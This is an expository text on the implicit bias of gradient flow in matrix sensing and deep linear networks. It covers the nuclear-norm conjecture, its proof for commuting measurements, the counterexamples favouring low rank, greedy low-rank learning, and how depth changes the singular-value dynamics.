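A diagonal linear network trained from small initial weights ends near the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. For matrices, the nuclear norm takes the place of the $\ell_1$ norm, and low rank takes the place of sparsity. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient flow on a product of two matrices, started close to zero, finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurements that commute. The conjecture is false for some measurements that do not commute, where the flow ends at a fit with lower rank and a far larger nuclear norm. But the flow does not always find the fit with the lowest rank either.

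### The model and the conjecture

Matrix sensing means recovering an unknown $d \times d$ matrix $X^*$ from $n$ numbers $b_i = \langle A_i, X^*\rangle$. The measurement matrices $A_i$ are known, and $\langle A, X\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement reveals one entry.

Suppose $X^*$ is positive semidefinite, meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and write the candidate as $X = UU^\top$ with a $d \times d$ matrix $U$. Every positive semidefinite matrix has this form, so the parameterisation does not limit the rank. A general product $UV^\top$ reduces to this case because it is a block of a larger matrix of the same form. The singular values of a positive semidefinite matrix are its eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries.

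Take the loss $\tfrac14\sum_i(\langle A_i, UU^\top\rangle - b_i)^2$, where the factor $\tfrac14$ only sets the speed. Gradient flow on $U$ then gives

$$\dot U = -GU, \qquad \dot X = -GX - XG, \qquad G = \sum_i \big(\langle A_i, X\rangle - b_i\big)A_i .$$

Gradient flow on the entries of $X$ would instead follow $\dot X = -G$, up to a rescaling of time. The factorisation multiplies the gradient by $X$ on either side, so $X$ changes faster in directions where it is already large.

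Gunasekar and colleagues tested the effect on symmetric $50 \times 50$ matrices of rank 2, using 300 random measurements, fewer than the 1,275 free entries in a symmetric matrix of that size. Gradient descent on a full-size $U$, with small initial values and small steps, recovered $X^*$ well. Gradient descent on the entries of $X$ fitted the measurements equally well but reconstructed $X^*$ poorly. The fits found through $U$ also had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm. Descent on $U$ still found fits with small nuclear norms from only 25 measurements, too few for any method to recover $X^*$.

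Their conjecture concerns the limit of small initialisation. Let $X_\infty(\alpha X_{\text{init}})$ be the endpoint of the flow started at $\alpha X_{\text{init}}$. For any full-rank $X_{\text{init}}$, if the limit

$$\hat X = \lim_{\alpha \to 0} X_\infty(\alpha X_{\text{init}})$$

exists and fits all the measurements, then $\hat X$ has the smallest nuclear norm among all positive semidefinite fits.

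Gunasekar and colleagues also searched for counterexamples among small problems. They took all 15 ways to observe four entries of a symmetric $3 \times 3$ matrix, assigned the observed entries values from a grid of ten, and discarded the cases with no valid completion. With small initialisations, nearly all runs came close to the smallest nuclear norm, and numerical error could account for the remaining deviations.

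On about 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, however, gradient descent found a fit with nuclear norm 8,876, while the smallest possible value was 8,391. Gradient descent's fit also predicted held-out ratings better, with a test error of 0.263 compared with 0.288 for the minimum-norm fit. Gunasekar and colleagues noted such gaps and suggested that the initialisation might not have been small enough, the numerical approximation might have been inexact, or the conjecture might need weakening.

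### The proof for commuting measurements

If the measurement matrices commute, they share a set of eigenvectors. With $\nu_i(t)$ again denoting the accumulated error on measurement $i$, let $S(t) = \sum_i \nu_i(t) A_i$. Then $\dot S = -G$, and the flow from $X(0) = \alpha I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, has the solution

$$X(t) = e^{S(t)}\,X(0)\,e^{S(t)} = \alpha\, e^{2S(t)} .$$

Rescale the accumulated errors by setting $Z = 2S/\log(1/\alpha)$, and let $z_k$ be the eigenvalues of $Z$. The eigenvalues of $X$ are then

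$$\lambda_k = \alpha^{\,1 - z_k} .$$

As $\alpha \to 0$, an eigenvalue of the endpoint can stay positive only if $z_k$ tends to 1. No $z_k$ can stay above 1, because $\lambda_k$ would then grow without bound. The same threshold applies to the coefficients of diagonal networks.

It remains to compare $\hat X$ with any other positive semidefinite fit $W$. Since $Z$ is a weighted sum of the measurement matrices, $\langle Z, \cdot\rangle$ takes the same value on every fit. Therefore, in the limit,

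$$\operatorname{trace}(W) \ge \langle Z, W\rangle = \langle Z, \hat X\rangle = \operatorname{trace}(\hat X).$$

The inequality holds because no eigenvalue of $Z$ exceeds 1, and the last equality holds because $Z$ has eigenvalue 1 on the range of $\hat X$. So $\hat X$ has the smallest nuclear norm.

As with least squares, the proof holds whatever the errors are, so it also covers flows that use only some of the measurements at a time.

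*Implicit Bias via Spectral Neural Networks and Non-Linear Matrix Sensing* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) extends this kind of result to a nonlinear model. In this model, $X$ is a weighted sum of matrices, each formed by applying an increasing nonlinear function to the singular values of a product $U_kV_k^\top$. The analysis requires all measurement matrices to share the same singular vectors, which serves the same purpose as requiring them to commute.

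Chu and colleagues prove that the flow converges to a fit, which the 2017 theorem had assumed, for a specific start in which one factor of each product is zero and the other has scale $\varepsilon$. They also prove that the endpoint's nuclear norm exceeds the minimum by at most a constant divided by a quantity that grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this bound tightens as slowly as the one for two-layer diagonal networks.

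### Why the proof fails for other measurements

The formula $X = e^S X(0) e^S$ assumes that the derivative of $e^S$ is $\dot S e^S$, which in general is true only when $S$ and $\dot S$ commute. Otherwise the solution is a product of many small exponentials in time order, and changing the order changes the result.

The path can then leave the set on which the proof depends. Small steps of size $\epsilon$ along $A_1$, $A_2$, $-A_1$ and $-A_2$, in that order, leave the path displaced from its starting point by an amount of order $\epsilon^2$ in the direction of the commutator $A_1A_2 - A_2A_1$. Combinations of such steps could generally steer the path towards any positive semidefinite matrix, even with only two measurements, so the set of reachable points is too large to exclude any fit.

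A proof for such measurements would have to use the errors that training actually produces. Gunasekar and colleagues expected these errors to vary smoothly, which would make the commutator terms negligible as $\alpha \to 0$, and their numerical checks supported this. The counterexamples below show that this expectation does not hold in general.

### Recovery under restricted isometry

The first strong result without commuting measurements came from Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*. They assume the restricted isometry property, which requires the measurements to nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. For rank $r$ and tolerance $\delta$, the condition is

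$$(1-\delta)\|X\|_F^2 \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \langle A_i, X\rangle^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|X\|_F^2$$

for every $X$ of rank at most $r$, where $\|X\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm.

Let $X^*$ have rank $r$, largest eigenvalue 1 and smallest nonzero eigenvalue $1/\kappa$. The theorem requires the property for rank $4r$, with $\delta$ at most a small constant times $1/(\kappa^3\sqrt r\log^2 d)$. Gradient descent starts from $\alpha$ times an orthogonal matrix, with $\alpha$ and the step size $\eta$ below explicit bounds. Up to constant factors, the result is

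$$\|U_TU_T^\top - X^*\|_F^2 \lesssim \frac{\alpha\sqrt d}{\kappa^2} \qquad \text{for} \qquad \frac{\kappa\log(d/\alpha)}{\eta} \lesssim T \lesssim \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{d\kappa\alpha}} .$$

This theorem covers finite steps and a finite initialisation. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the time to recovery grows only logarithmically in $1/\alpha$, while the guarantee holds for a period that grows like $\alpha^{-1/2}$. For Gaussian measurement matrices and a moderate $\kappa$, about $d r^2\log^3 d$ measurements suffice, far fewer than $d^2$ when $r$ is small.

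The mechanism is easiest to see with unlimited Gaussian measurements, where $G$ divided by the number of measurements becomes $X - X^*$. Outside the range of $X^*$, nothing makes $U$ grow, and the term $-XU$ shrinks it. With limited data, $G$ still behaves like $X - X^*$ as long as $X$ is nearly low-rank, so the proof has to show that $U$ reaches the answer before the part of $U$ outside that range has grown.

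For $r = 1$, Li, Ma and Zhang show that the wanted part grows by a factor of at least $1 + \eta/3$ per step until it reaches half its final length, while the unwanted part stays below $9\delta$. The path therefore stays close to a set of low-rank matrices that depends on the targets $b_i$, whereas the set that confines the path in the commuting proof depends only on the measurement matrices.

However, when restricted isometry holds, recovering the true matrix $X^*$ does not show whether a method minimises nuclear norm or rank. If $W$ were another fit of rank at most $r$, then $W - X^*$ would have rank at most $2r$ and every measurement of it would be zero, so restricted isometry would force $W = X^*$. The true matrix is therefore the fit with the lowest rank, and under these conditions it also has the smallest nuclear norm, so minimising either quantity would recover it. Arora, Hu and colleagues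 (2019) raised this objection in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*.

Matrix completion does not satisfy the property, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank 1 but all its measurements are zero.

To tell the two candidates apart, Arora and colleagues studied matrix completion problems with too few observed entries for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover the target, a random $100 \times 100$ matrix of rank 5 or 10. They measured the effective rank, a smooth version of rank defined as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one. It equals $k$ when a matrix has $k$ nonzero singular values, all equal.

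With many observed entries, gradient descent on the factors and nuclear-norm minimisation gave the same matrix. With fewer, gradient descent found solutions with lower effective rank, higher nuclear norm and smaller reconstruction error than nuclear-norm minimisation did. Making the initialisation of the two-matrix model smaller strengthened its tendency towards low rank. This counts against the explanation that the earlier gaps in nuclear norm arose because the initialisation was too large.

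### Learning one eigenvalue at a time

The preference for low rank comes from the order in which eigenvalues grow. Suppose that the data reveal all of $X^*$, with eigenvalues $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$, so that $G = X - X^*$. Starting at $X(0) = \alpha I$, the matrix $X$ keeps the eigenvectors of $X^*$, and each eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ follows its own equation:

$$\dot\sigma_i = 2\sigma_i(\mu_i - \sigma_i), \qquad \sigma_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i}{1 + \left(\mu_i/\alpha - 1\right) e^{-2\mu_i t}} .$$

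At first $\sigma_i$ grows like $\alpha e^{2\mu_i t}$, and it levels off near $\mu_i$. For small $\alpha$ the transition is sharp and takes place at about

$$t_i = \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2\mu_i} .$$

For eigenvalues 3 and 1 with $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, these times are about 2.3 and 6.9.

| Time | $\sigma_1$ (target 3) | $\sigma_2$ (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 |
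| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 |

Between the two transitions, the matrix is nearly rank 1. In this example, only one matrix fits the data, so the order of learning cannot affect the final matrix. With fewer measurements, a rank-1 matrix may fit all the data. If so, the errors vanish after the first transition, and the second eigenvalue never grows.

The early behaviour is similar with partial data. While $X$ is near zero, $G$ stays close to its value at $X = 0$, which is $-Q$ with $Q = \sum_i b_iA_i$, so $U$ grows like $e^{tQ}U(0)$. The component of $U$ along the top eigenvector of $Q$ soon outgrows the others, as in power iteration, a standard method for computing top eigenvectors.

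This also indicates how small the initialisation must be. Let $\mu_1 > \mu_2$ now denote the two largest eigenvalues of $Q$. When the first component of $X$ reaches size 1, the second has size $\alpha^{1 - \mu_2/\mu_1}$. In the example above, this is $\alpha^{2/3}$, or 0.0001.

The separation is much weaker when the eigenvalues are close. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) ran experiments on a $20 \times 20$ completion problem where the two eigenvalues were 6.23 and 5.41. The exponent is then only 0.13, so making the second component ten times smaller at this stage requires an $\alpha$ about 40 million times smaller. Factorisations of three or more matrices are much less sensitive.

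### Greedy Low-Rank Learning

Li, Luo and Lyu proposed that the whole path of gradient flow from an infinitesimal start follows a simple algorithm, which they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. It works as follows:

1. Start with $X_0 = 0$ and a matrix $U$ with no columns.
2. Compute $-G$ at the current matrix $X_{r-1}$ and find its largest eigenvalue and the corresponding unit eigenvector $u_r$. If the eigenvalue is not positive, stop, because no positive semidefinite matrix has a lower loss.
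3. Otherwise, add a small multiple of $u_r$ to $U$ as a new column, which raises the permitted rank by one.
4. Run gradient descent on all columns of $U$ until it reaches a stationary point. Call the result $X_r$ and return to step 2.

All columns keep moving in step 4. An older greedy method, rank-1 matrix pursuit, keeps the chosen directions fixed and adjusts only their coefficients.

Li, Luo and Lyu prove the correspondence for the first phase under mild conditions. The largest eigenvalue of $Q$ must be positive and strictly larger than the second, and the initialisation must keep a fixed share of its size along the top eigenvector as it shrinks. After a suitable shift in time, the flow's path then converges to the algorithm's rank-1 path as $\alpha \to 0$. If the rank-1 path stays bounded and ends at a matrix that fits the data, the flow ends at the same matrix in the limit.

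This gives a recipe for refuting the conjecture: find data for which the first phase already ends at a fit, but one with a large nuclear norm. Li, Luo and Lyu use a $4 \times 4$ completion problem with a constant $R > 1$, in which question marks stand for unobserved entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & ? & 1 & R \\ ? & ? & R & ? \\ 1 & R & ? & ? \\ R & ? & ? & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

A positive semidefinite matrix satisfies $x_{11} + x_{44} \ge 2x_{14}$ and $x_{22} + x_{33} \ge 2x_{23}$, so every fit has trace at least $4R$. The matrix with $R$ on both diagonals and 1 elsewhere attains this bound and has rank 2.

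The top eigenvector of $Q$ has the form $(p, q, p, q)$, and gradient descent on a single column preserves that form. The only nonzero stationary points of this form are $\pm(1, R, 1, R)$. The loss falls below its value at zero, so the first phase must end at one of these points. Both give the same rank-1 matrix, which fits the data and has trace $2R^2 + 2$. For $R = 100$, the selected fit therefore has rank 1 and nuclear norm 20,002, even though a rank-2 fit has nuclear norm 400. This holds for every full-rank $X_{\text{init}}$, so the conjecture is false.

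The theorem concerns the limit $\alpha \to 0$, but for $R = 100$, $\alpha$ must be extremely small before the limit is a good approximation. The two largest eigenvalues of $Q$ are 100.5 and 99.5, so when the first component reaches size 1, the second has size $\alpha^{0.01}$. At $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ that is about 0.87, so the matrix is still far from rank 1.

A milder version of the example, with $R = 2$, is more relevant to practice. The eigenvalues are 2.56 and 1.56, and the second component is below 0.005 at the same $\alpha$. The two criteria still conflict, because the rank-1 fit has a nuclear norm of 10 and the minimum is 8.

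### A problem in which every norm diverges

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a conflict that rules out every norm at once. They consider a general product $W = W_2W_1$ and a $2 \times 2$ matrix with three observed entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_{11} & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every fit has determinant $-1$ and therefore rank 2. The product of the two singular values is 1, so as $|w_{11}|$ grows, the larger one tends to infinity and the smaller one to zero. The fits get arbitrarily close to rank 1 only as $|w_{11}|$ tends to infinity, whereas the nuclear and Frobenius norms are both smallest at $w_{11} = 0$.

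Suppose that the determinant of $W$ is positive at the start and that the factors are balanced, meaning $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1W_1^\top$. Under gradient flow, each singular value of $W$ then grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size. It can approach zero but never reach it in finite time, so the determinant stays positive and

$$w_{11}w_{22} > w_{12}w_{21} .$$

As training fits the data, the right-hand side tends to 1 and $w_{22}$ tends to 0, so $w_{11}$ must tend to infinity. Razin and Cohen prove that every norm grows at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{loss}}$, while the distance to the nearest rank-1 matrix shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\text{loss}}$.

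For many common random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the scale. The divergence result assumes that the loss converges to zero. Razin and Cohen prove this convergence when the product starts at $\alpha I$ with $0 < \alpha \le 1$, and in their experiments with random starts, gradient descent also drove the loss towards zero.

The conjecture applies only if a limiting matrix exists, so this example does not formally contradict it. But changing the observed zero to 0.01 produces a conflict even when the limit exists. If the flow starts from a positive determinant and converges to a fit, the fit's determinant, $0.01w_{11} - 1$, cannot be negative, so $w_{11}$ is at least 100. The nuclear norm is then at least 100.01, while the minimum is 2, at $w_{11} = 0.01$.

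Razin and Cohen conclude that rank minimisation may be a more useful description than norm minimisation, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) builds on this view.

### When the flow misses the lowest rank

For some patterns of observed entries, the rank description fails too. Suppose the data fix the diagonal entries of a symmetric $2 \times 2$ matrix at 3 and 1 and leave the off-diagonal entry $t$ free. Every positive semidefinite fit has trace 4, so all of them minimise the nuclear norm. The fits with $t = \pm\sqrt3$ have rank 1, and the rest have rank 2.

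Since $G$ is diagonal, gradient flow only rescales each row of $U$. The endpoint is therefore $t = \sqrt3\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the initial angle between the two rows. When the flow starts from $\alpha I$, the rows are perpendicular, so it ends at $t = 0$, and the two eigenvalues grow as in the table above. Unless the rows start parallel, the endpoint has rank 2, however small $\alpha$ is.

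The greedy algorithm also misses the rank-1 fits. Its first phase ends at the matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 0, and its second changes the 0 to 1, again giving $t = 0$. The flow from a generic start ends at a nonzero $t$, so the two methods reach different solutions here.

The disagreement is possible because the general equivalence needs certain conditions after the first phase. Li, Luo and Lyu's theorem for later phases assumes that $X_r$ is a local minimum of the loss among matrices of rank at most $r$. The diagonal example violates this assumption, because tilting the single column of $U$ towards the second axis lowers the loss. The theorem also assumes that $-G$ at $X_r$ has a unique largest eigenvalue, and that the flow passes close to $X_r$ with a non-negligible displacement along the corresponding eigenvector.

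Li, Luo and Lyu expect such conditions to hold for typical data but left the proof to future work. Their experiments support this. On a $20 \times 20$ completion problem of rank 3 with about 30% of the entries observed, gradient descent's path approached the greedy path as the initialisation shrank, for all 20 random starts.

Work from 2026 leaves the general question open. *Compressive Sensing* suggests, by analogy with the vector case, that small initialisation should favour low rank, and supports this with recovery experiments on $20 \times 20$ matrices of rank 2. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) studies a narrower question: how perturbing the target changes the period of training when the matrix is nearly low-rank.

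Even a complete proof of the equivalence would not show that training finds the lowest rank. The greedy algorithm raises the rank only when it gets stuck, but it can get stuck at a stationary point even when a better matrix of the same rank exists. Razin and Cohen note that finding the lowest-rank fit is computationally hard in the worst case, so they describe gradient descent as searching for low rank only locally.

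## What does adding layers change in deep linear networks?

A deep linear network multiplies its input by $N$ weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them. For an input $a$ it computes $Wa$, where

$$W = W_N W_{N-1} \cdots W_1 .$$

With more layers, the output is still a linear function of the input. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, a network of any depth can represent every matrix $W$. Adding layers does change training, because gradient descent updates the factors, and a step in one factor changes $W$ by an amount that depends on all the others. The matrix factorisations of the previous section are the case $N = 2$.

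### Adjacent layers stay balanced

Let $G$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $W$. By the chain rule, gradient flow moves layer $j$ according to

$$\dot W_j = -(W_N \cdots W_{j+1})^\top\, G\, (W_{j-1} \cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiply the equation for layer $j+1$ by $W_{j+1}^\top$ on the left, and the equation for layer $j$ by $W_j^\top$ on the right. Both right-hand sides become $-(W_N \cdots W_{j+1})^\top G\, (W_j \cdots W_1)^\top$, so $W_{j+1}^\top \dot W_{j+1} = \dot W_j W_j^\top$. Adding the transpose of this equation to itself gives

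$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} - W_j W_j^\top\right) = 0 .$$

This is the matrix version of the law that keeps $u^2 - v^2$ constant for a product $uv$, and it is just as general.

Two adjacent layers are balanced if the matrix in brackets is zero, and gradient flow keeps balanced layers balanced. Starting every layer at the same multiple of the identity makes them exactly balanced. With random starting weights of size $\alpha$, the matrix is of order $\alpha^2$ and stays that size while the weights grow.

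Balanced layers have the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of each layer line up with the input directions of the next. The stretches therefore multiply along fixed chains, and a singular value $\sigma$ of $W$ comes from a singular value $\sigma^{1/N}$ in every layer. In symbols, replacing $W_1W_1^\top$ by $W_2^\top W_2$ and working outwards gives

$$WW^\top = (W_NW_N^\top)^N, \qquad W^\top W = (W_1^\top W_1)^N .$$

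### An equation for the product

By the product rule, $\dot W$ is the sum of the terms $W_N \cdots W_{j+1}\, \dot W_j\, W_{j-1} \cdots W_1$. Inserting the equation for $\dot W_j$ leaves $G$ between two symmetric products, and balance turns these into powers of $WW^\top$ and $W^\top W$:

$$\dot W = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} (WW^\top)^{\frac{N-j}{N}}\; G\; (W^\top W)^{\frac{j-1}{N}} .$$

This equation no longer contains the individual layers. For $N = 1$ it is ordinary gradient flow, $\dot W = -G$. For $N = 2$ and a positive semidefinite $W$ it is $\dot W = -WG - GW$, the equation from the previous section. Arora and colleagues point out that for three or more layers, no penalty added to the loss can make gradient descent on $W$ itself reproduce this motion exactly.

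Now let $u_r$ and $v_r$ be the singular vectors that belong to the singular value $\sigma_r$. Its speed is $u_r^\top \dot W v_r$, and each of the $N$ terms contributes the same power of $\sigma_r$, so

$$\dot\sigma_r = N\,\sigma_r^{\,2 - 2/N}\, p_r, \qquad p_r = -u_r^\top G\, v_r .$$

The number $p_r$ measures how strongly the data drive change along that pair of directions. Depth appears only in the factor multiplying $p_r$. The constant $N$ speeds up all singular values equally, but the power of $\sigma_r$ makes larger ones change faster for a given $p_r$.

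| Depth $N$ | Exponent $2 - 2/N$ | Speed at $\sigma = 1$ relative to $\sigma = 0.1$ | Same ratio for percentage growth | Weaker value when the stronger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 21.5 | 2.15 | 0.006 |
| very large | 2 | 100 | 10 | 0.002 |

The two middle columns assume that the data pull equally on both singular values. At depth 2, the two values then grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays constant. At depth 3 or more, the larger value grows by a higher percentage, so the ratio of the larger to the smaller increases.

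In the last column, two singular values start at 0.001 and one has twice the pull of the other. Arora and colleagues solve this case, which arises when there is a single measurement and the singular vectors have stopped turning. At depth 1, the weaker value ends at half the stronger one. At depth 2, when the stronger value grows by some factor, the weaker one grows by the square root of that factor. At depth 3, the weaker value never exceeds 0.008, however large the stronger one becomes.

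The equation is less reliable at the very start of training from random weights. An imbalance of order $\alpha^2$ is negligible once the weights reach size 1, but at the start the squared weights are no larger than the imbalance. For example, a product $\sigma = uv$ with $u^2 - v^2 = \delta$ changes at a speed of $\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4\sigma^2}$ times the pull. This factor is proportional to $\sigma$ only once $\sigma$ is well above $\delta$. Below $\delta$, $\sigma$ grows at a nearly constant rate, as it would without a second layer.

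### Depth in matrix completion

To test whether depth matters in practice, Arora and colleagues also ran the previous section's completion experiments with factorisations of depth 3 and 4. The matrices were $100 \times 100$, of rank 5 and 10. All hidden layers had width 100, so the layer widths did not limit the rank. The step size and the standard deviation of the initial weights were both 0.001.

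With many observed entries, depths 2, 3 and 4 all recovered the matrix well. When there were too few entries for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover the matrix, depths 3 and 4 reconstructed the missing entries much more accurately than depth 2. In that range, depth 3 gave a lower effective rank than depth 2 but a higher nuclear norm. Depth 4 gave results indistinguishable from depth 3.

A smaller initialisation strengthens the low-rank tendency at depth 2, but it had no visible effect at depths 3 and 4. Arora and colleagues allow that depth 2 might eventually match the deeper networks, but only from starting weights far smaller than practitioners use. On this evidence, adding layers may make an existing low-rank tendency effective at ordinary initialisation scales rather than create a new one.

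They also tracked the singular values during training, on a rank-5 matrix with 2,000 observed entries and on 10,000 film ratings from MovieLens. In both cases, as the growth equation predicts, each value stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly, more abruptly at depth 3 than at depth 2.

### Why a quasi-norm does not explain the effect

One might guess that a deeper factorisation minimises something closer to the rank. The natural candidates are the Schatten quasi-norms, which measure a matrix by

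$$\sum_r \sigma_r^{\,p}, \qquad 0 < p < 1 .$$

The sum $\sum_r \sigma_r^p$ is the nuclear norm at $p = 1$ and tends to the rank as $p$ tends to 0. The choice $p = 2/N$ looks especially plausible because the representation cost of $W$ in a sufficiently wide network of depth $N$ is $N\sum_r \sigma_r^{2/N}$.

Arora and colleagues refute this guess by extending the two-layer theorem about commuting measurements to every depth. If every layer starts at $\alpha I$, then under the same conditions, at any depth, the limit as $\alpha \to 0$ has the smallest nuclear norm among positive semidefinite fits.

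The proof follows the two-layer one. For $N \ge 3$ the eigenvalues of $W$ are

$$\lambda_k = \alpha^N (1 - z_k)^{-N/(N-2)},$$

where the $z_k$ are again the eigenvalues of a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. Depth changes the exponent but leaves the threshold at $z_k = 1$, as it did for diagonal networks, and the rest of the two-layer argument goes through unchanged.

A small case shows the conflict with the quasi-norms. Let the data on a $3 \times 3$ matrix require $w_{11} = w_{22}$ and $w_{11} = w_{33} + 1$. The deep factorisation ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0. Now put a number $t$ between 0 and 1 in the two off-diagonal positions of the top left block:

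$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & t & 0 \\ t & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix still fits the data. Its eigenvalues are $1 + t$, $1 - t$ and 0, so its nuclear norm is 2 for every $t$. But for any $p$ below 1, $(1+t)^p + (1-t)^p$ is less than 2 for small nonzero $t$. The selected matrix is therefore not a local minimum of any Schatten quasi-norm. It does not have the lowest rank either, since $t = 1$ gives rank 1.

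This theorem is compatible with the completion experiments because the settings differ in two ways. With commuting measurements and an identity initialisation, the eigenvectors of $W$ stay fixed and training changes only its eigenvalues. In matrix completion, the singular vectors change too. The theorem also concerns the limit $\alpha \to 0$, whereas the experiments used a nonzero $\alpha$, for which a sharper separation of singular values can change the result. Arora and colleagues suspected that no single norm or quasi-norm covers both cases, and that an explanation has to account for the training trajectory.

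### Greedy rank learning with more layers

Li, Luo and Lyu follow that path by extending Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which raises the permitted rank by one whenever training gets stuck. In the deep version, the new direction is again the top eigenvector $u$ of $-G$ at the current matrix, but every factor has to grow to include it. The first factor gains a small multiple of $u$ as a new column, the last gains the same multiple of $u^\top$ as a new row, and each factor in between gains one small diagonal entry. The rest of the algorithm is the same.

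As in the previous section, let $\alpha$ be the scale of the product, so that $W$ starts at $\alpha I$, and let $\mu_1 > \mu_2$ be the two largest eigenvalues of $-G$ at zero. Li, Luo and Lyu prove that for $N \ge 3$ the flow follows the greedy algorithm's rank-1 path through the first phase as $\alpha \to 0$. They assume that $\mu_1$ is positive and that no eigenvalue of $-G$ at zero is larger in absolute value.

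As depth grows, the guaranteed distance between the two paths at a fixed time shrinks more slowly with $\alpha$. This distance reflects both how far the flow is from the greedy path and how far it is from having rank 1, but only the distance from rank 1 affects which kind of matrix training finds. When the first eigenvalue has grown to size 1, the second eigenvalue is at most a constant times $\alpha$ at depth 3 or more, compared with about $\alpha^{1 - \mu_2/\mu_1}$ at depth 2. If the rank-1 path ends at a fit, then under a further regularity condition the flow also comes within a constant times $\alpha$ of that fit.

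The difference is large when the eigenvalues are close, as in the completion problem with eigenvalues 6.23 and 5.41. If $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ and we treat the pulls as constant until the first component reaches size 1, the growth equation gives the following values.

| Depth | Starting size of each layer | Second component | Waiting time relative to depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 1 |
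| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | about 14 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.00006 | about 70 |

At depth 2 the matrix still visibly has rank 2. Making the second component ten times smaller requires an $\alpha$ 40 million times smaller at depth 2, but only roughly ten times smaller at depth 3. The deeper models reach a small second component from larger initial layer weights, but, like deep diagonal networks, they spend much longer near zero.

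The advantage of greater depth should compound over several phases. At depth 2, each phase raises the size of the unwanted components to a power below 1, which depends on the gap between eigenvalues. In deeper models, the first phase only multiplies their size by a constant. Li, Luo and Lyu conjecture that later phases do the same, and their experiments on a $20 \times 20$ matrix of rank 3 are consistent with this. Gradient descent passed the same stationary points at every depth, but came much closer to them with three or more layers. The order of magnitude in $\alpha$ does not improve beyond depth 3, which fits the near-identical completion results at depths 3 and 4.

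### One output brings back the Euclidean norm

If the network has a single output, $W$ is a single row, which we can write as a vector $w$ of coefficients. Its only nonzero singular value is the Euclidean norm of $w$. The tendency towards low rank therefore has no effect, because there is no second singular value to hold back.

For squared loss, let $g = \sum_i (a_i \cdot w - b_i)\,a_i$ and let $\hat w$ be $w$ scaled to unit length. The equation for the product becomes

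$$\dot w = -\|w\|^{2 - 2/N}\left(g + (N-1)(\hat w \cdot g)\,\hat w\right).$$

Extra layers make $w$ move $N$ times as fast along its own direction as across it. This is not a mirror flow for $N \ge 2$, so the method that worked for diagonal networks does not apply directly. Azulay and colleagues found a way round the obstacle for two layers: let time run at a varying speed, which changes when the flow reaches each point but not which points it visits. The same idea works at any depth if the layers are balanced, because the equation above implies

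$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{w}{\|w\|^{1 - 1/N}}\right) = -\|w\|^{1 - 1/N}\, g .$$

The right-hand side always lies in the span of the inputs. The vector in brackets on the left is, up to a constant, the gradient of the convex function $\|w\|^{1 + 1/N}$. By the same KKT argument as for least squares, a flow that starts at $w_0 \ne 0$ and fits the data ends at the fit that minimises

$$\|w\|^{1 + 1/N} - \left(1 + \tfrac1N\right)\frac{w_0 \cdot w}{\|w_0\|^{1 - 1/N}} .$$

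The second term shrinks like $\|w_0\|^{1/N}$ as the initialisation $w_0$ approaches zero. The rest is an increasing function of $\|w\|$, so training selects the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, as gradient descent on ordinary least squares does when it starts from zero.

For $N = 2$, this is the formula Azulay and colleagues prove for balanced layers. They also show that the limit holds for two-layer networks of any width without exact balance, provided the flow reaches zero error. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, prove the limit at every depth. They give conditions on the starting weights that guarantee convergence, rather than assuming it. Each hidden layer must start at least as large as the next in every direction, and the last hidden layer must start strictly larger than the output layer.

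In the running example, $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, suppose the coefficients start at $(0.01, 0)$. A one-layer network ends at $(1.01, 2.00)$, two balanced layers end at $(1.12, 1.94)$, and three end at $(1.30, 1.85)$. For the same starting coefficients, a deeper network ends farther from the smallest-norm fit, $(1, 2)$. Depth makes less difference if each layer instead starts at the same size $\alpha$, because $\|w_0\|$ is then $\alpha^N$ and the distance from the smallest-norm fit is proportional to $\alpha$ at every depth.

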